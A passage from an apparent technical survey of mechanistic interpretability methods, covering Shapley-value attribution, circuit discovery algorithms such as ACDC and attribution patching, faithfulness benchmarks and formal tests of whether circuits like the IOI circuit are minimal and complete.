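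Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used Shapley values to divide credit among five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. RAD18 and REV3 got the largest shares. The researchers also fitted a formula with a separate term for each important group of genes. Every term includes RAD18, so the formula predicts zero survival without it. But RAD18's Shapley value under the same formula is only about 43%, because the genes in each term split that term's credit equally. The share alone therefore doesn't show that RAD18 is indispensable.

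The component with the largest Shapley share can be one that has almost no effect when ablated alone. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. Neuron 0 ranked first in their Shapley analysis, but silencing it alone made almost no difference. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the whole neuron, which removed that connection and ten others, did hardly any.

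The Shapley analysis thus drew attention to a neuron that single ablations had missed. But Fakhar and Hilgetag go further and say that an element with a value of 80 accounts for 23% of the network's performance. This is true only in the sense that the elements' shares add up to the total performance. Neuron 0 has a high share, yet the network plays about as well without it, which nobody could predict from the share.

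The best evidence for such scores comes from removing the components they rank highest. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored all 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter detects one pattern across an image. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. When they ranked filters by neuron conductance, a rival score based on gradients, they had to remove twice as many to reduce the classifier to guessing.

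Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair a second network, which classified faces by gender. They removed the filters with the most negative shares of accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and race, without needing to know what those filters did. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original data.

Dixit and colleagues scored the 256 experts, or sub-networks, of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight experts and sends each token through two of them. The researchers then tested the scores from arithmetic tasks on school maths problems, of which the model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts lowered it to zero. These results are useful to someone who wants a smaller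 model. The researchers say that their method shows what each unit does but not how it does it. Even the first claim is too strong, because a unit's share of the credit gives only the average size of its contribution.

### What the average costs

Like the full group formula, an exact calculation needs the output for each of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ components, so researchers usually sample orders at random instead. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orders, which took just under nine days on one GPU.

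Sampling adds an error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. The relative error is largest for small shares. Suppose any one of 256 components is enough to produce an output. Each component then contributes only when it comes first, which happens about four times in 1,000 random orders, give or take two. The estimated shares of these identical components could easily differ by a factor of three.

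Ghorbani and Zou wanted only the top 100 filters, so they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly above or below the cut-off. This made the scores less precise but saved time. On the smaller face network, it took about a tenth as many samples. They also skipped the early part of each order, where so many filters are missing that the network doesn't work and restoring one more makes no difference. Their scores therefore mostly reflect each filter's effect in networks intact enough to function.

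Another way to save work is to predict the missing results. Kaufman and colleagues had data for 21 of the 32 combinations of yeast genes. In a study of eight pairs of sensory neurons in a roundworm, they had data for only 31 of the 256 combinations. Their predictor explained 79.6% of the variance in the yeast data and 65% to 80% in the worm data. They argue that the prediction errors tend to cancel out when averaged, provided the predictor isn't biased.

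A shortcut that takes less computation is to ignore interactions among three or more components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this to choose which attention heads to prune from GPT-2 and two other language models, scoring each head by its own term plus half of every pairwise term that includes it. In the two-of-three example, this would give each component a score of 1 instead of ⅓, for a total of 3. The method's terms are also entropies rather than ablation effects. They measure how much the heads' most-attended positions vary across 500 maths problems, so they can't show what the output would lose without a head.

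Calculating Shapley values also requires choosing what it means for a component to be absent, which more computing power wouldn't settle. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each filter's output with its average, while Dixit and colleagues left the removed expert out of the computation altogether. The choice can decide the result. Yavuz's 12 neurons would share 27% of the answer's margin if "absent" meant set to zero, but almost nothing if it meant given their values from other capital-city questions. Shapley values depend on this choice more than single ablations do, because most of the networks they average over have many components missing at once.

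### Splitting an effect when the causal order is unknown

Epidemiologists trying to split an effect between two mediators that may influence each other often don't know which influences which, so they can't say which one the effect passed through. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, avoid having to know this by replacing each person's mediator values with random draws.

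Let $a$ be the exposure and $a'$ the reference level, as before. Let $\tilde M_1(a)$ be a random draw from the values that the first mediator takes under $a$ among people with similar background characteristics, made independently of the draw for the second mediator. The interventional indirect effects are then

$$\text{IE}_1 = E\big[Y(a, \tilde M_1(a), \tilde M_2(a'))\big] - E\big[Y(a, \tilde M_1(a'), \tilde M_2(a'))\big]$$

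$$\text{IE}_2 = E\big[Y(a, \tilde M_1(a), \tilde M_2(a))\big] - E\big[Y(a, \tilde M_1(a), \tilde M_2(a'))\big]$$

Each effect is the result of shifting one mediator's distribution while leaving the other's unchanged. The definitions don't require knowing the causal order, but the researcher still has to choose which mediator to shift first. In the OR case, where both mediators go from 0 to 1, $\text{IE}_1$ is 1 and $\text{IE}_2$ is 0. In the AND case, $\text{IE}_1$ is 0 and $\text{IE}_2$ is 1. Swapping the mediators' labels changes which one gets the credit, so this split corresponds to a single order in the Shapley calculation.

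These two effects and the direct effect don't always add up to the total. The remainder comes from a change in how the mediators vary together, which is lost when the mediators are drawn independently. Suppose two mediators are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Without the exposure, they are independent and match half the time. With it, they always match. The exposure raises the average output by ½, but neither mediator's own distribution changes, so both indirect effects are zero and the remainder is the full ½.

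The remainder was substantial in Vansteelandt and Daniel's example. They studied 29,580 women with breast cancer in northern England and asked why those in affluent areas were 2.8 percentage points more likely to survive for a year. The rounded parts add up to slightly less than the total.

| Route | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither mediator | 1.3 |
| Age and stage of cancer at diagnosis | 0.7 |
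| Treatment | 0.02 |
| How treatment depends on age and stage | 0.7 |

About a quarter of the gap, 0.7 points, cannot be assigned to either mediator alone. Women with advanced cancer were less likely to have major surgery, and this pattern was much stronger in poorer areas. The researchers interpret the 0.7 points as the gain expected if poorer women's treatment depended on age and stage in the same way as richer women's, though they warn that the analysis simplifies a good deal. Dividing the 0.7 points between the two mediators would have hidden this difference between areas, which is the most interesting finding.

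The layers of a neural network largely fix the causal order, so a method that works without knowing that order has less of an advantage there. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, nevertheless adapted the method to networks that must pass their decisions through named concepts, such as "climb" or "dive" for a simulated aircraft. They took concept values from separate test inputs, switched them one group at a time, and averaged the effects over all orders of switching, which turns the interventional effects into Shapley values.

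In the researchers' own network, the concepts that applied to the situation accounted for 94.5% of the effect on the aircraft's controls. In an earlier design, which also identified the concepts accurately, they accounted for 50.0%, the same as if the effect were spread evenly over the four concepts. Shares are a sensible way to compare the two designs, but they aren't portions of the net change, because the researchers dropped the sign of each effect before dividing. The researchers also drew each concept's value independently, so the calculation leaves out any effect that depends on how concepts normally vary together.

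### When "complete" only means that the scores add up

The efficiency axiom is also called completeness, which is easily confused with the completeness of a circuit. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) treats "efficiency" and "completeness" as the same property. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) states it for integrated gradients, which scores the features of an input by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. The method is complete in the sense that the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs on those two inputs. A circuit, by contrast, is complete if it contains everything the network uses for a behaviour. Shapley values for the 26 IOI heads would add up to the joint effect of those heads whatever the other 118 did.

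*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains why one might want the scores to have a fixed sum. They then account for the whole change in the output, so each score can represent a portion of it. Scores on a common scale are also easy to compare. For example, Dixit and colleagues found that Mixtral's middle layers contributed much more to arithmetic than to recalling capital cities.

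The scores can be unreliable for predicting what the model would do if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. The paper proves that this kind of inference is unsafe for methods whose scores add up to the total and which, when features don't interact, score each feature as if it were alone. For flexible models such as neural networks, these scores are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in one feature, because models with identical scores can respond in completely different ways.

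The theorem is about small changes to input features and doesn't directly cover ablating components. But the OR and AND cases show the same failure: the shares are identical, even though removing one component leaves the output intact in the OR case and eliminates it in the AND case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For components, that means ablating the group in question, as Dixit and colleagues did when they removed 70 experts and measured the remaining accuracy.

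## Building a circuit and testing whether it is enough

After ranking components, researchers still have to work out where the circuit ends and how its components connect. They do this either by tracing back from the output by hand or with a search algorithm. They then run the resulting circuit alone to see how much of the behaviour it reproduces.

### Tracing back by hand

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit back from the logits by path patching, using their judgement to narrow the search at each stage. Earlier heads can influence a name mover through its queries, keys or values, and the researchers focused on the queries. They set the values aside because name movers seemed simply to copy, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task.

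The S-inhibition heads pass on mainly the position of the repeated name, so the researchers also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads supply that position. Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences where the position was different had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences that changed the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. This is better evidence of a connection than high scores for both groups of heads, because it shows what information the connection carries.

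Building a circuit by hand is slow. It finds only heads that, in the intact network, influence something already found, so it missed the backup name movers at first.

### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and others published in 2023, starts from the whole network and removes connections, as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe:

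1. List the connections in order, from the output back to the input.
2. Replace what passes along the first connection with its value on the corrupted input.
3. If the output measure hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the connection.
4. Go on to the next connection, keeping all earlier removals.

The connections that remain after testing form the circuit. Each connection is tested separately, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 connections to test.

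Keeping earlier removals in place helps ACDC handle redundant connections. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC removes the first one it tests and then has to keep the second. Ablating each connection separately would have given both a score of zero. But ACDC's circuit includes only one of the two connections that the network uses, and the order of testing determines which.

Some of ACDC's apparent failures came from how researchers scored it. One test used a Tracr model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of the model's connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but patching in a value from another input leaves it intact. The original test counted the connection as part of the true circuit, but the algorithms searched by patching, which could not show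 that the connection mattered. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to search for the circuit and to define the correct answer, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Estimating every effect from gradients

Attribution patching estimates effects instead of measuring them. The gradient of the output measure $Y$ shows how fast it changes as an activation $a$ changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives an estimate of the noising effect:

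$$\text{noising effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}\Big|_{\text{clean}}$$

One backward pass computes the gradients for every activation, so a pair of inputs needs only about three passes through the network in total. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses these gradients to score connections.

The estimate is exact only where $Y$ is linear in the activation. Suppose $Y$ equals $a$ up to 1 and then stays at 1, and $a$ falls from 2 on the clean input to 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the change of 2 in $a$ gives the correct effect of 1. Each extra point requires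 another backward pass.

Averaging lets EAP-IG give redundant components some credit, but its scores no longer show whether the output needs both components or only one. Write $M$ AND $B$ as $MB$, and $M$ OR $B$ as $M + B - MB$, with both components going from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient at the clean input gives $M$ a score of 1 for AND and 0 for OR, as noising does. The average gradient along the path gives ½ in both cases, as the Shapley value does.

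Attribution patching can make large errors in real models. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), it underestimates the effect of head 4.11, one of the IOI circuit's two previous token heads, by a factor of 4.4. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, the overlap between its top five heads and those found by exact patching was 70.1%. The overlap was 73.0% with ten-step integrated gradients and 83.2% with a correction that also uses the curvature of $Y$.

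Gradient methods can also select components that matter for many tasks, not just the one being studied. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads selected for different tasks in Qwen3-1.7B. The heads ranked highest by EAP-IG overlapped between tasks more than twice as much as those selected by exact patching. For three of five tasks, removing EAP-IG's top heads harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were selected for.

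### Learning a mask

A third approach trains the circuit directly. Each connection gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its activation with the corrupted one:

$$a \;\leftarrow\; \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists Edge Pruning and DiscoGP among the methods that work this way. Because the masks are trained jointly, these methods can respond to combinations of components that scoring each component separately misses.

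The results depend on how researchers set the penalty, and training can be unstable. Each circuit size also needs its own training run. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids these separate runs by choosing a random size at every training step. Its method, MAttr, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour. This produces a single ranking from which researchers can take a circuit of any size. Covering the same range of sizes with two older mask methods took about 50 times as much compute.

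JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced, does the reverse. It patches the candidate components instead of the rest of the network, and favours sets that do the most damage. It begins with large sets and gradually shrinks them. It can also hold later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate. In the IOI circuit, this changes which group looks more important:

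| Group ablated | Effect when other heads can respond | Effect with later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

However, holding all the later heads fixed during the search gave worse circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and mixed results in Qwen3. With its default settings, JuntaLearner also did hardly better than patching one head at a time. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 and single-head patching 0.64 for the damage from removing the circuit, and both scored 0.59 for how well the circuit works alone. JuntaLearner's clearest gain was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97. Interactions between heads can be large, but allowing for them has so far improved the choice of heads only slightly.

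### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure it, Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside the IOI circuit and compared the average logit difference, $F$, with that of the full model:

$$F(M) = 3.56, \qquad |F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46, \qquad \frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer induction heads. It fell short by only 0.1, recovering about 97%. The larger circuit was less faithful, even though the network uses the extra heads. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete, and the researchers tested completeness separately.

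An average can also look good because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference the IOI circuit recovered on each prompt. The middle half of the results spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Recovery was consistently higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first. Miller and colleagues argue that if a circuit describes the real mechanism, its recovery should vary little from prompt to prompt.

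The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 5 and 2. Both pairs average 3.5, so dividing the averages gives 100% recovery. Dividing on each prompt first gives 83% and 200%, which average 142%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and averaging the per-prompt percentages instead gives substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit.

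Miller and colleagues also found that the score depended on how they did the ablation. Using values from individual sentences instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Averaging over more sentences raised it, and cutting connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The 87% therefore depends on the testing procedure as well as the circuit, and comparing it with a percentage from another study means little unless both used the same procedure.

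### Current standing on the MIB benchmark

The 2025 MIB benchmark tests every method the same way on 12 combinations of model and task. It uses each method's ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plots their faithfulness against size, where 0 is the network with everything patched and 1 is the full model. The main score, CPR, is the area under this curve. A second score, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

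*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of EAP-IG had the best average in the original results. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that MAttr was first on the official leaderboard, with a CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits typically favor the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. They can probably do this easily by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers. Arora and colleagues note that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because the largest circuit is the whole network.

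The methods rank differently when overshooting counts as an error. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared circuits made of whole components and added up 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations, so a perfect method would score 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0. But MAttr did better on a third score, which gives small circuits more weight and no credit for exceeding 1, because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. MAttr is therefore better for finding a few components that can produce the answer, and JuntaLearner is better for matching the model's actual performance.

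### Beyond the average on the original sentences

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the IOI circuit alone on sentences that repeat "Mary" as well as "John". These sentences had already proved harder for the full model.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
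|---|---|---|---|
| One (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did far better than the model, but only because of how the test works. The circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and the only route it leaves open into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". The knockout blocks the route from the second "Mary", so the circuit can detect only the repetition of "John", the name it needs to avoid. When the researchers searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the same heads with some extra connections. The heads generalise well, even though the original circuit doesn't describe how the model uses them here.

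The circuit can also go wrong on ordinary sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word with the model's, across a million pairs of clean and corrupted sentences. The average divergence was 5.15, and the worst was 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

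Another possible explanation is that the test paired clean and corrupted sentences freely, so the two could mention different objects and places, whereas the original data varied only the names. Components outside the circuit could then bring in unrelated content from the corrupted sentence. The result still shows that the circuit doesn't isolate the task from the surrounding content, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit misses part of how the model chooses a name. A circuit for the greater-than task matched the model much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top-ranked year was the same as the model's.

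Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, performance on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the intact model does on it.
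- Minimality: removing any connection should make more difference than removing one from a randomly added path.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none of the tests. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or half of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

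The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always worse by a negligible amount fails, and one with large errors in both directions can pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, and the researchers didn't study how often it would miss one.

They also ran easier tests against random circuits. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from arbitrary. But when they used values from corrupted sentences, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. The ablations of all 144 heads described earlier gave the same result. Large damage is therefore not enough to show that researchers have found the right circuit.

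### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Researchers estimate scores from a limited number of prompts, so a circuit depends partly on which prompts they drew. Suppose a connection's true effect is 0.03, the threshold for including it is 0.02, and the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 100 prompts then has a standard error of 0.02, and the connection is included in about 69% of samples. Two researchers with separate samples would disagree about it 43% of the time. A connection with the same variation but an average effect of zero would still be included 16% of the time. With thousands of connections to score, many such mistakes are likely.

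Bootstrapping helps find the doubtful connections by repeatedly resampling the same prompts, with replacement, and scoring the connections again. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used it to identify connections with consistent scores. Together with two changes to how they assembled the circuit, this gave more faithful circuits on several MIB tasks. Bootstrapping helps guard against chance variation in which prompts were sampled, but if the prompts all come from 15 templates, it can't show how the connections would score on a new template.

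### Proof over a whole region of inputs

Testing more inputs never covers all of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit $C$ agrees with its network $G$ for every input in a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$, to within a tolerance $\delta$:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}$$

The region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. To obtain the proof, researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. They use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, to check that the outputs of the two never differ by more than $\delta$ within the region.

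They built circuits by removing components one at a time, checking each removal either on sample inputs or with the verifier. The table shows how often the resulting circuits agreed with the network throughout the region.

| Image dataset | Agreement, checked on samples | Agreement, checked by proof | Average size, samples and proof | Time, samples and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 50 min |
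| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

A few extra components were enough to make the circuits reliable. The researchers can also prove that a circuit keeps working whatever values the removed components take, as long as some input in the region could produce them. This removes the need to choose a replacement value arbitrarily. But these networks are small image classifiers, and verification doesn't yet scale to the largest models.

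### Which of the circuits that agree?

Even perfect agreement on every input doesn't single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components. The network combines the components with XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

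The output always equals $x_2$, because $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. The circuit containing only $v_1$ gives the same output by copying the second input. The circuit containing $v_2$ and $v_4$ also gives this output, by starting from the first input and correcting it. Of the 64 subsets, 16 match the network on all four possible inputs, so choosing between them requires evidence from inside the network.

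A preference for small circuits narrows the field, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four grades, each stricter than the one before:

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It can't lose at least one of its components | All six: it can lose $v_6$ but not $v_1$ |
| Locally minimal | It can't lose any single component | $v_1, v_2, v_3$: it can still lose $v_2$ and $v_3$ together |
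| Subset-minimal | It can't lose any component or group | $v_2, v_4$: a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary components if they cancel each other out. Niels and Iván describe a network in which one component does the whole task and two others always output +1 and −1. Removing either of these two ruins the output, so both look essential, but removing both changes nothing. If a researcher treats the pair as one component, that component is superfluous. Whether a circuit is minimal therefore depends on what the researcher counts as one component.

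Removing components in a single pass, as ACDC does, guarantees only that the search reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit. That circuit is also subset-minimal if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The IOI circuit violates this condition at a tolerance of 0.2, for example, because the smaller circuit was off by 0.1 and the larger one by 0.46. Hadad and colleagues' proofs can ensure that the condition holds by covering every value a removed component might take, including its value when it is put back.

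To look for the smallest possible circuit, they search for blocking sets, which are groups of components that a faithful circuit can't leave out entirely. Suppose an output needs $A$ and either $B_1$ or $B_2$. The smallest blocking sets are $\{A\}$ and $\{B_1, B_2\}$, so a faithful circuit needs at least two components, one from each set. In their experiments, they searched for blocking sets of up to three components. This always gave a lower limit on the circuit's size, and sometimes gave a circuit that they could prove faithful.

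### How hard the search is

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many of these searches are intractable in general. It studies networks made only of MLP layers, with each neuron as a component. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output on a single input is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. Requiring the circuit to work on every input puts the problem in a class thought to be harder still. Under similar assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

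A quasi-minimal circuit for one input, by contrast, is easy to find. In GPT-2 small, one could list all 144 heads in any order. A circuit with none of them fails and one with all of them works, so when adding heads in that order, at some point one more head turns failure into success. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about eight tests. The head added at that point is essential to the circuit, but any number of the heads before it may be useless.

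Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of methods such as ACDC, which run in polynomial time and so are unlikely to solve the hard problems. These methods can find circuits that work on the test data and contain something essential, without being minimal or faithful on other data.

The proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks may still have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests that they don't. For circuits that only have to work on given inputs, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem and use existing solvers, which are good but not guaranteed to be fast.

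Despite the proofs, testing an already proposed circuit on a given input takes only a single run. Researchers can also feasibly check whether a behaviour survives every possible loss within a small group of components, because the number of tests depends on the size of the group, not the size of the network. For the three name movers and their eight backups, they would need to test 2,048 combinations.

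## Testing whether the circuit leaves anything out

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour exactly and still contain only half of what the network uses. Wang and colleagues show this with an imaginary network of two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough to give the right answer. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. $C_1$ alone and the whole network both score 1, so $C_1$ is perfectly faithful. But if we remove $C_1$ from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the network still scores 1 because it has $C_2$.

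### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the network

Wang and colleagues turned this example into a general test. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the network, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any subset of the circuit's components. The incompleteness score for $K$ is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ knocked out". A complete circuit has a low score for every possible $K$. When $K$ is empty, the score is just the gap in faithfulness, which is 0.46 for the IOI circuit. A complete circuit therefore has to be faithful, but a faithful one needn't be complete.

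They doubt that training often produces perfect duplicates, but they expect more redundancy when researchers study only a narrow part of what a network does. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a third that predicts country names. The first two do different jobs in general, but on a narrow enough set of questions they may have nearly the same effect.

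The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They removed ten random sets of heads, then each class of heads in turn. The gaps between the circuit and the full network were all small, so the circuit looked complete. They then ran a greedy search, which built up the removed set $K$ one head at a time, choosing each from ten randomly drawn heads. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. Larger gaps may well exist, because the published procedure selects each head by its effect on the circuit, without measuring its effect on the full network.

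So the circuit is missing something, but the test doesn't show what. The sets that the search found mix heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret them. One set, for example, contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

The test distinguished the full circuit from the smaller one, which had scored better on faithfulness (a gap of 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit). The smaller circuit has no backup name movers. When the three name movers are removed, it has no heads left that copy "Mary", while the network loses only about 5% of its logit difference. Random removals also showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. However, the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so the full circuit is better only on the easier versions of the test.

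Completeness alone would reward a circuit for including everything, so Wang and colleagues paired it with a test of minimality. Each head $v$ in the circuit has to make a difference after the removal of some set $K$ of other heads:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

Because $K$ can be chosen freely, redundant components can count as necessary. In the example with two sub-circuits, removing a component of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is working, but ruins the output once $C_2$ has been removed. The table gives some of the results for IOI.

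| Head | Heads already removed | Logit difference with the head | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | The other two duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 (backup name mover) | All other name movers, of every kind | 0.45 | 0.41 |

All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The standard is lenient. Head 9.0 contributes only 0.04 in the case Wang and colleagues chose for it. Head 9.6 passes even though removing it improves the answer, because the score ignores the direction of the change.

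This is nearly the opposite of the minimality that Hadad and colleagues prove for their circuits. $C_1$ and $C_2$ together pass Wang's test, but they fail even the weakest of Hadad's four grades of minimality, because the combined circuit stays faithful when any single component is removed. In a network with redundant parts, the smallest faithful circuit is incomplete.

### Removing the whole circuit

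Many researchers test completeness by removing the entire circuit from the network and checking that the behaviour disappears. This takes one ablation instead of millions, and circuits often pass easily. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit lowered accuracy to 0.0% in 69 of 75 cases, all in Pythia models, and to 0.44% in the other six.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues prefer this removal test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) because sampling subsets gives unstable results. For circuits found by ACDC, the incompleteness score averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6 when they sampled five random sets, and the standard deviation was still 0.6 with thirty sets. The removal test had a standard deviation of only 0.13, but it is steadier because it always removes the same thing. A circuit that fails badly on a few sets and passes on the rest,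 as the IOI circuit does, would be expected to give results that vary widely from one $K$ to the next.

The two tests can also give different results. Suppose the output requires a component $U$ and either of two others, $B_1$ or $B_2$, and a researcher proposes the circuit $\{U, B_1\}$.

| Removed from both | Circuit's output | Network's output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | The circuit is faithful |
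| $U$ and $B_1$ | 0 | 0 | The circuit passes the removal test |
| $B_1$ only | 0 | 1 | The circuit is incomplete |

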